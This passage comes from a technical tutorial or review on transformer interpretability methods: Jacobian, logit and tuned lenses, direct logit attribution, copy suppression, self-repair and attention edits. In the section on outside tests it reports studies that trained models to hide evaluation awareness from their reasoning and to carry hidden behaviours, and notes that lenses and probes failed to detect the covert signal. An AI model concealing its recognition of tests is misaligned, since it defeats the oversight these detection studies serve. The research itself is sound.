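If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Computing $J_l$ takes one backward pass per entry of the state, so 768 for each prompt in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, though ten passages were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stopped one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

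Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code differs slightly from the formula. The code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each passage, where states have unusual statistics. Summing makes little difference to the readout. If all passages are equally long and all pairs of positions count equally, it multiplies $J_l$ by a constant, which the normalisation removes.

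The Jacobian lens averages over many texts because a derivative on a single prompt mixes the effect a direction tends to have on the model's output in general with effects peculiar to that prompt. For example, on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a state in the middle of the model may represent "spider", but strengthening it should mostly raise the score of "8". In other texts, the same change might raise the score of "spider" or of a word about insects. Averaging weakens the prompt-specific effects and keeps the general one.

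This also favours some kinds of information. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens preferentially picks out "coherent features". Petrowitsch and colleagues describe these as directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A direction that raised the score for "Google" in half of all texts and lowered it equally in the other half would cancel out, even if the model relied on it heavily in every text.

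### Why a derivative and a fitted map can disagree

One might expect a fitted map and an average derivative to come out the same, since both approximate the later layers by a matrix. Under ideal conditions they would. If $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a smooth function of $x$ alone, Stein's lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(x-\mu)\big]$$

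The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out the deviations when the conditions fail.

They fail in a transformer. The states aren't normally distributed, and the tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error. A final state also depends on the stream at other positions, which is correlated with the state under study. A fitted map absorbs those correlations, whereas the derivative measures the effect of changing one state while holding the others at that layer fixed.

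The two lenses also differ in the constant. In one version of the previous section's small example, layer 3 stores its state with the entries swapped, as (7, 17). If layer 4 swaps them back and adds (0, 24) for every prompt, the final state is (17, 31), with "Google" ahead of "Apple" by 1.7.

| Lens at layer 3 | Converted state | Margin for "Google" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (7, 17) | 2.3 |
| Tuned lens | (17, 31) | 1.7 |
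| Jacobian lens | (17, 7) | −2.3 |

The logit lens is wrong here too. The tuned lens learns both the swap and the constant, so it matches the final answer exactly. The Jacobian lens captures only the swap, because the derivative of a constant is zero. It gives the content of the layer 3 state, which favours "Apple". Both corrected readouts are accurate, even though they favour different candidates.

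### The three lenses on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts for which the model must work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They number layers as percentages of the model's depth. In one prompt, the model must work out "Mars" to answer "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some readouts.

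For a larger test, they assembled six sets of prompts: multihop questions like this one, associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that is a single token. They recorded the concept's best rank across layers at a chosen position, then combined these ranks into a score that equals 1 if a lens ranks the concept first at some layer for every prompt.

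The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token is unlikely to show anything else. The scores should be interpreted in light of the prompt sets' design, which deliberately penalises early prediction of the output.

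A concept can appear in a readout without the model using it, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the effect of erasing lens directions from the residual stream. Each lens assigns every token a direction, and for the J-lens these are the rows of $W_U J_l$. On multihop prompts, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as erasing the logit lens or tuned lens direction.

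They also swapped one concept for another. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each concept's direction the state contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, this changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step factual prompts, swaps along J-lens directions produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. At all three model sizes, J-lens directions changed the answer substantially more often than directions from the other two lenses.

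A lens built from causal effects should be expected to have some advantage on these causal tests, though its derivatives came from general text and not from the test prompts. A more serious worry is that the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so that the swap would edit the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which is evidence against this. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts this argument in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. But on some prompts in his own replication, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

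### Predicting the output or describing the state

The ranking reverses when the test is to predict the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens did this best at every depth. The J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence from the model's output than the logit lens through most of the network. They regard the J-lens's poor prediction as a strength, because the directions that best predicted the answer were not the ones that best revealed how the model reached it.

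The tuned lens is thus better for estimating the model's output from the state at layer $l$. The J-lens estimates which words that state makes more likely, now or later, averaged over many texts. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study whether models recognise dangerous requests, likewise says that the lens's distribution shows what a model could put into words and shouldn't be read as a next-token prediction.

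Much of the J-lens's gain comes from counting effects on later positions. When Gurnee and colleagues counted only effects at the same position, the lens beat the logit lens by a small amount, as Nanda notes. In his example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" while processing "Jordan", well before it needs the word, so a readout limited to the token after "Jordan" may miss it. In the iPhone prompt, "Apple" could also appear at the "iPhone" position, where the next word is "was". At the final "by", however, a high J-lens score for "Google" could mean either that the model is about to output the word or that the word is likely to come up later in the text. A J-lens margin therefore doesn't show when "Google" becomes the next-token prediction.

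The tuned lens can also mislead anyone comparing candidates. Gurnee and colleagues found that through roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the tuned lens's directions closely matched those of the logit lens, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When they removed the constant $b_l$, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. The matrix $A_l$ therefore had almost no effect in those layers, and the tuned lens's better predictions came from $b_l$, which is the same for every input.

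An early tuned lens readout can therefore have a lower perplexity than the logit lens without having extracted anything more from the state. It has mostly learned what the model tends to output on average. Subtracting logits doesn't remove the problem, because the constant adds this amount to the margin:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w_{\text{Google}} - w_{\text{Apple}}) \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (b_l - \bar{b}_l)\big)$$

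where $\bar{b}_l$ is the mean of the entries of $b_l$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the converted state. If the model predicts "Apple" more often than "Google" in general text, this term may well put "Apple" ahead before the state holds anything about phones. Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on Claude. Checking another model only requires running its tuned lens again with $b_l$ set to zero.

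### Limits of the Jacobian lens

J-lens readouts are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. In the last few layers they switch to showing the next token, and all three lenses agree. That leaves the middle layers, where some users fix one depth in advance. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, takes its readouts at two-thirds of the depth in every model. It also compares the J-lens with the R-lens, a variant by Blank and colleagues that alters the backward pass so that errors build up less, and describes the R-lens as cleaner in earlier layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the R-lens changes only which directions stand out, not the states or the vocabulary.

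Like the logit lens, the J-lens has one direction per token, so words that span several tokens show up as fragments, such as "black" on a transcript involving blackmail and "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues tried a remedy they call the template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the model's states just before the word would appear. This gives a single direction for each whole word on the list, including "blackmail", but doesn't cover other words. They also report that the method shares some of the tuned lens's problems.

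Readouts also show words that play no part in the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the J-lens to the open Olmo-3-7b models, treats its readouts as descriptions, not as evidence of causal use. Nanda expects many false positives and some misses. He would use the lens to generate hypotheses and test them with other methods.

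### Tests outside Anthropic

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal states, so the published comparison depends on Anthropic's own measurements. But Anthropic released its code and prompts, and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, announced ready-made lenses for 12 models, including versions of Gemma and Llama. Nanda reports that he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six of Anthropic's prompt sets on an open model, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on typing errors. These results make it unlikely that the advantage is specific to Claude.

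The J-lens gave weaker results on harder tasks. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its response whenever it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the sign as a known label and tried to predict it from earlier states with 22 J-lens readouts, most of them based on the probability the lens assigned to words about evaluation or deployment. None recovered the label reliably. Ten linear probes and a language model trained to answer questions about activations also failed, so the difficulty isn't specific to the J-lens. They had also fitted the lens to the original model and applied it to the retrained one, which may have reduced its accuracy.

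Petrowitsch and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, then looked for them in the weight changes. They extracted the main directions of change at each layer and converted these into tokens. A good readout would rank a word naming the hidden behaviour near the top. In 10 of 12 settings, the J-lens gave that word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. It rarely gave a better rank once they combined all the layers, because it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many of them. The logit lens similarly favours certain words whatever the prompt, so the J-lens needs the same check with unrelated prompts.

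A refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, called the J++-lens, did better. It sorts a layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate concepts. It also uses a backward pass that limits noise. In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, it ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. However, unlike the J-lens, it needs labelled examples.

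A lens's score can depend as much on the test model as on the lens. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train small OLMo2 and Gemma models to show the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the variants so that each showed the quirk about equally often. The scores of both the logit lens and the J-lens still varied strongly with the training method, so success on one specially trained model is weak evidence of success on another.

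The usual Jacobian lens can also fail because of a model's architecture. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that run the same layers several times. The usual method, which targets the final state of the whole run, failed on both looped models in the study. Choosing different target states produced usable lenses, and intervening along their directions changed the models' answers as predicted.

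The least favourable result for the J-lens comes from GPT-2. A LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it highest at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worst at this task, so the result doesn't contradict them. The post also scored the tokens one to five places further ahead, which should suit the J-lens better, but at layer 9 of GPT-2 small the J-lens was still behind by 8 to 9 natural-log units, a factor of at least 3,000 in probability.

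The post's author fitted the J-lens on 30 passages and later on 150, far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000, and didn't test prompts with known intermediate concepts. So Gurnee and colleagues' main finding remains untested on GPT-2. But the iPhone prompt tests which of two next tokens GPT-2 small will favour, and the post gives no reason to replace the logit lens with the J-lens for that purpose.

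## Splitting the margin among blocks and heads

A lens shows the margin after each layer, but not how much each component added to it. In the four-layer logit lens example, the readout moved towards "Google" at layer 3, even though that layer's output favoured "Apple", because the scale of the state had changed. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem by measuring every component's output on the scale of the final state.

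The final state is the sum of all components' outputs. Call one such output $c$ and the mean of its entries $\bar{c}$. Putting the sum into the final normalisation and subtracting the two logits gives

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{c} \frac{d \cdot (c - \bar{c})}{\sigma} + (w_{\text{Google}} - w_{\text{Apple}}) \cdot \beta, \qquad d = \gamma \odot (w_{\text{Google}} - w_{\text{Apple}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final state in the actual run. Each component has one term, and the part with $\beta$ is the same for every prompt. GPT-2's attention blocks also add a fixed bias vector that belongs to no head, so an exact sum needs a term for that too. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that such biases carry no information about the particular input.

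A head's output is itself a sum over earlier positions. Let $u_j = W_O v_j$ be the vector the head would write if it put all its attention on position $j$. The term for that head and that position is then

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{d \cdot (u_j - \bar{u}_j)}{\sigma}$$

The heads of GPT-2 small have 2,880 such terms at the last position of a 20-token prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits logits in the same way to compare how much two groups of input tokens contribute to the next token.

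The terms add up to the margin only if they all use the same $\sigma$. Applying the logit lens to a single head's output would divide that output by its own standard deviation, which makes weak outputs look strong. Ortu and colleagues leave $\sigma$ out of their formula for blocks, which multiplies the terms by a factor that differs from prompt to prompt.

### A worked example

In the four-layer example, the final state is (17, 31), its root mean square is 25, and the rows of the unembedding matrix are (3, 0) for "Apple" and (0, 3) for "Google". Suppose layer 4 contains two heads, A and B, and an MLP block, and together they add (0, 24).

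| Component | Output | "Apple" | "Google" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and layer 1 | (−1, −1) | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Layer 2 | (8, 2) | 0.96 | 0.24 | −0.72 |
| Layer 3 | (10, 6) | 1.20 | 0.72 | −0.48 |
| Layer 4, head A | (−10, 0) | −1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Layer 4, head B | (5, 20) | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Layer 4, MLP | (5, 4) | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Sum | (17, 31) | 2.04 | 3.72 | 1.68 |

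The terms add up to 1.68, the margin in the model's output. Layer 3 now has a negative term, as it should.

We can split head B's contribution further by position. Suppose the head puts 80% of its attention on the position of "Google", where $u_j$ is (5, 24), and 20% on another position, where $u_j$ is (5, 4). The first position then contributes 1.82 to the margin and the second −0.02.

A positive term means the component's output raises "Google" relative to "Apple", and a negative term means the opposite. Head A has the second-largest positive term only because it lowers the logit of "Apple". It adds nothing to the logit of "Google", so someone who tracked that logit alone would have dismissed the head.

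Whether a head "lowers" one answer or "raises" the other depends on the zero point, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The usual zero point is the head's average effect over the vocabulary. Head A adds 0.40 to the third token, "the", so its average effect is −0.27. Relative to that average, it lowers "Apple" by 0.93 and raises "Google" by 0.27, so the margin term is still 1.20.

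Some heads mainly lower the logits of candidate answers. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model that places digits in a grid with constraints on rows, columns and boxes. When a digit is already in a column, one head lowers that digit's logit in all the other cells of the column, supporting the allowed digits mostly by ruling out the forbidden ones.

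### The name-completion circuit

The best-known use of these ideas is a study of how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured the margin of the right name over the repeated one. The margin averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name was ahead in 99.3% of them.

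To find the heads that act on the output directly, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a similar sentence containing three random names. The replacement could affect the logits directly or through MLP blocks, but not through other heads. Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the margin. Replacing L10H7 or L11H10 increased it, so these two heads normally shift the margin toward the wrong answer.

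Wang and colleagues call the first three "name movers". On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers took the state at a name's position after the first MLP block and calculated what each head would write if it attended only there. The name was among the top five resulting tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For L10H7 and L11H10, the figure was 98% once the researchers reversed the sign of the heads' output, so these two heads lower the scores of the names they attend to. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) likewise found that L10H7 and L11H10 consistently lowered the right answer's score, while layer 9 did most to raise it.

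The name movers depend on four heads in layers 7 and 8 to select which name to copy. These heads attend to the second "John" and write information that changes the name movers' queries, so that the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The complete circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the margin when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average.

They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentions "Mary" again cut the average margin to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher than the correct one 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

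### Copy suppression in L10H7

Wang and colleagues speculated that the two negative heads help the model hedge against its own mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what L10H7 does on ordinary web text and found a more specific role. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components raise "love", which has already appeared, as the next word.
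2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for words such as "war".

In the name task, the earlier components are the name movers, and they raise "Mary". L10H7 lowers "Mary" for the same reason that it lowers "love", so the sign of its term in a particular task depends on whether the copied word is right. In the iPhone prompt, the copied word is false, so suppressing it helps the true answer. Ortu and colleagues say this suppression is the main way factual information reaches the output.

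McDougall and colleagues tested the second and third steps using the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to only that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token was among the ten whose logits fell most. To test attention, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The matching token had the highest score in 95.7% of cases. The match was weaker when the query came from the token's embedding after the first MLP block. This makes it unlikely that the head simply matches similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

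They then measured how much of the head's behaviour these steps account for. They removed everything from its output except two things. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the vector that lowers that same token. And they kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as the most likely next words. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence from the normal output after this reduction, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average, the share explained is

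$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

The first restriction alone preserved 81.1% and the second alone 95.2%, so most of the loss came from discarding what the head writes about other tokens. Among the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, the two restrictions together preserved 88.1%.

The figure covers only the direct path to the logits, though most of L10H7's effect on prediction error goes through that path. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and in real text its attention depends on more than the predicted token's unembedding vector. They found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

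### Direct and total effect

The four heads that steer the name movers strongly affect the answer, but mostly by changing what other heads do. Attribution is limited here because this indirect effect is credited to the name movers.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two experiments to distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. Both replace the component's output, for example with zeros or with its output on another prompt. The experiment for the direct effect holds all later components at their original outputs, while the one for the total effect lets them run again with the changed input. If $\sigma$ is fixed and the replacement is zeros, the direct effect is the component's attribution term with its sign reversed.

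Because the margin is a sum, the total effect is the direct effect plus all the changes in later components' terms:

$$\Delta\text{margin} = \Delta_{c} + \sum_{k \text{ later}} \Delta_{k}$$

again with $\sigma$ fixed. In Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, McGrath and colleagues found that replacing an early layer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect. Very late layers have few components after them, so there the direct effect was the only sizeable one.

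Two newer methods trace the contributions further back. *Every Component Is a Lookup* starts with the direct terms and divides each head's credit among the earlier components that supplied its queries, keys and values, repeating this until it reaches the input tokens. *DePass* (2025) works forwards, dividing every state into parts, such as one per input token, and carrying them through each layer so that they still add up to the final logit. Either method could give some of the credit to the heads that steer the name movers.

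### Components that erase earlier outputs

A component can also have a large attribution term but no real influence on the answer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer research model. Head L0H2 writes a vector in the first layer, and heads in the third layer (layer 2, counting from zero) remove it.

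The ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$ measures how much of a vector $b$ remains in a state $a$. It is 1 when the vector is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For L0H2's output, the ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the vector. Hiding L0H2's output from the value inputs of these heads kept the ratio at 0.91, so the heads were responding to L0H2 rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

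Direct logit attribution still assigns L0H2 a term for the vector it wrote, and assigns the erasing heads terms of the opposite sign. The terms add up to the correct total, but individual terms can be misleading. Across the model's two leading candidates at each position in 30 texts, the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this. On "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and attribution assigns part of that margin to L0H2. When they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its term hardly changed. The terms of the four other heads that contributed most on their respective prompts changed a great deal. L0H2 outputs much the same vector whatever its input, and "bottom" is one of the tokens that this vector promotes.

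Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different right answers, which exposes constant terms of this kind. They also recommend replacing components' activations to measure indirect effects. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, but McGrath and colleagues found a related pattern in a much larger model, where late MLP blocks often lower the logit of the currently leading token.

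### Self-repair

Measuring the total effect can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named "backup name movers", had begun to copy the right name. The removal test made the name movers look almost dispensable, even though attribution had given them the largest positive terms.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so leads it to develop spare capacity. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it and also compensates. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one Chinchilla layer at a time with outputs from other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top token on 1,209 factual prompts. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest,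 later components restored about 70% of what the logit had lost. Some of this came from later attention layers contributing more, and the rest from MLP blocks lowering the top token's logit less than before. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from these MLP blocks.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

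Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final state, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after removal, then with no other response

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

If a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. They also found small sets of MLP neurons that cancelled a head's output and stopped when that output was removed, though the neurons differed between prompts.

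Copy suppression produces self-repair in the same way. Once the name movers are removed, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, and L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair among later heads in the name task to these two heads. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers are absent than when they are copying it.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activity step by step from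 its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later unit, such as another neuron, contributed to the margin. The result was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" and $\gamma$ are constants for that unit. A component that switched on only after a loss would show a flat stretch followed by a rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit contributed more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the values in between fairly well.

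On this account, the later units respond to the main signal all the time, and deleting a component only makes the response visible. That fits L10H7, which lowers the predicted name's logit even without any intervention. The account is also consistent with a backup head that contributes nothing on the normal run. For instance, a head with an "own" value of 2 and a slope of −2 contributes 0 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2 at $\lambda = 0$. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

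The same scale helps explain why deletion gives such noisy results, since the effect of setting a neuron to zero can vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on a true statement and 8 on the matching false one. Setting the 10 to zero moves it five times as far as swapping in the false statement's value would, which is far more than is needed to reverse the signal. If the values were 10 and −10, zero would be the midpoint, so deletion would move the activity only half as far as the swap and would remove the signal exactly.

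Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't refute the 30% estimate, because exchanging a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the final state the way removing a whole head usually does. Their evidence for the newer models comes from a single task with a one-word answer. They also chose the later units for output weights that favour or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so negative slopes may be less common among other units.

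## Editing attention weights

To see how the margin would change if a head put more or less weight on some position, researchers change that weight and run the rest of the model. Direct logit attribution doesn't show this because it only splits up the margin of a finished run.

### Four ways to change one weight

Suppose a head at the final "by" reads from three positions with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the first of them holds "Google". There are four common ways to change the weight on "Google":

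- Attention scaling multiplies the weight after the softmax and leaves the other weights as they are. With a factor of 5, the row becomes (2.5, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to 3.
- Score shifting adds a constant to the score before the softmax. Adding ln 5 multiplies $e^{s_{ij}}$ by 5, and the softmax then divides everything by the new total. The row becomes (0.83, 0.10, 0.07).
- Attention knockout sets the score to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight becomes zero and the other positions share what it had, which gives (0, 0.6, 0.4).
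- Zeroing sets the weight to zero after the softmax, with no redistribution. The row is then (0, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to 0.5.

Ortu and colleagues use attention scaling. Papers don't always specify the edit, and phrases such as "removing attention" can mean either knockout or zeroing. The choice of edit can change the sign of the result.

### What the edits do to the margin

Attention scaling by a factor $\alpha$ changes only one term of the head's output $h_i$. With the value vector written out as $v_j = W_V\,\mathrm{norm}(x_j)$, where $W_V$ is the value matrix, the new output is

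$$h_i' = h_i + (\alpha - 1)\,A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,\mathrm{norm}(x_j)$$

Direct logit attribution gives this link a term in the margin. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, the direct change in the margin is $(\alpha - 1)$ times that term. Setting $\alpha = 5$ adds four times the term, and zeroing the link ($\alpha = 0$) subtracts it.

L10H7 tends to lower the logit of the word it reads from, so its term for "Google" should be negative. Scaling up its weight on "Google" should therefore move the margin towards "Apple". This prediction covers only the direct effect, and it becomes less accurate for large scaling factors because adding a long vector changes $\sigma$.

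Score shifting and knockout also change the other weights. With $\alpha$ as the factor applied to $e^{s_{ij}}$, the sum of the row before renormalising is $1 + (\alpha-1)A_{ij}$. Dividing by it gives

$$h_i' - h_i = \frac{(\alpha-1)\,A_{ij}}{1+(\alpha-1)\,A_{ij}}\,\big(W_O v_j - h_i\big)$$

Knockout is the case $\alpha = 0$. The change now depends on the difference between the vector position $j$ supplies and the head's overall output before the edit. If every position supplied the same vector, neither edit would have any effect.

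Suppose the example head would add 2 to the margin if it read only from the first position, 3 if only from the second, and 1 if only from the third.

| Edit to the weight on "Google" | Row | Head's direct contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 2.10 |
| Attention scaling by 5 | (2.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.10 |
| Score shift of ln 5 | (0.83, 0.10, 0.07) | 2.03 |
| Knockout | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 2.20 |
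| Zeroing | (0, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.10 |

The link to "Google" contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 to the margin. Attention scaling and zeroing both reflect this, since increasing the weight raises the margin and removing it lowers the margin. Score shifting and knockout suggest the opposite because "Google" supplies 2, slightly less than the head's average of 2.1, so moving weight to it lowers the margin and moving weight away raises it.

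In models such as GPT-2, the value vectors include a fixed bias. The weights in a normal row sum to one, so the bias is added to the head's output once, but if the row is scaled to sum to 3, the bias is added three times. Some software moves this bias out of the heads when it loads a model, which doesn't affect a normal run but changes the result of attention scaling.

### What each edit tests

Knockout and zeroing test whether the answer depends on a link. If the probability of "Google" falls sharply when the final "by" can't attend to the attribute position, the answer depended on that link. Scaling tests whether strengthening a link is enough to change the answer. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same link. For example, a head that normally puts a weight of 0.01 on "Google" may matter little to the answer, but could still reverse it if a researcher multiplied the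 weight by 100.

An attention head's effect can come from the weight $A_{ij}$, which sets how much position $j$ contributes to the head's output at position $i$, or from the value vector $v_j$ at position $j$. To test the value vector, a researcher keeps the weights fixed and replaces $v_j$, for instance with the value vector from another prompt. Replacing $v_j$ with zeros doesn't separate the two, because a zero weight and a zero value vector both remove the product $A_{ij}v_j$ from the sum that forms the head's output.

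Activation patching copies a state or a head's output from a run on another prompt. It shows which components carry the difference between the two prompts, but patching a head's output doesn't separate changes in where the head attends from changes in the information it moves. Attention edits need no second prompt and can target one head's attention from one position to another. However, they can produce vectors that no prompt would, whereas a patched vector comes from a real run.

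### Cutting links during factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used knockout to trace how a known fact reaches the last position. They tested GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". For each model, they kept only the prompts it answered correctly, about 1,200.

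They divided each prompt into the subject ("Beats Music") and the remaining words, which express the relation. They blocked attention from the last position to one of these groups, in every head of several neighbouring layers at once (9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J). They moved this window of layers through the network and recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed.

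Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the relation words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

Most of the subject information came from the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues blocked every subject position except one. The probability usually fell by 50% to 100% when they blocked the last subject token, but usually did not fall much when they left it open. This fits the causal mask, which lets only the last of the subject tokens attend to the whole name.

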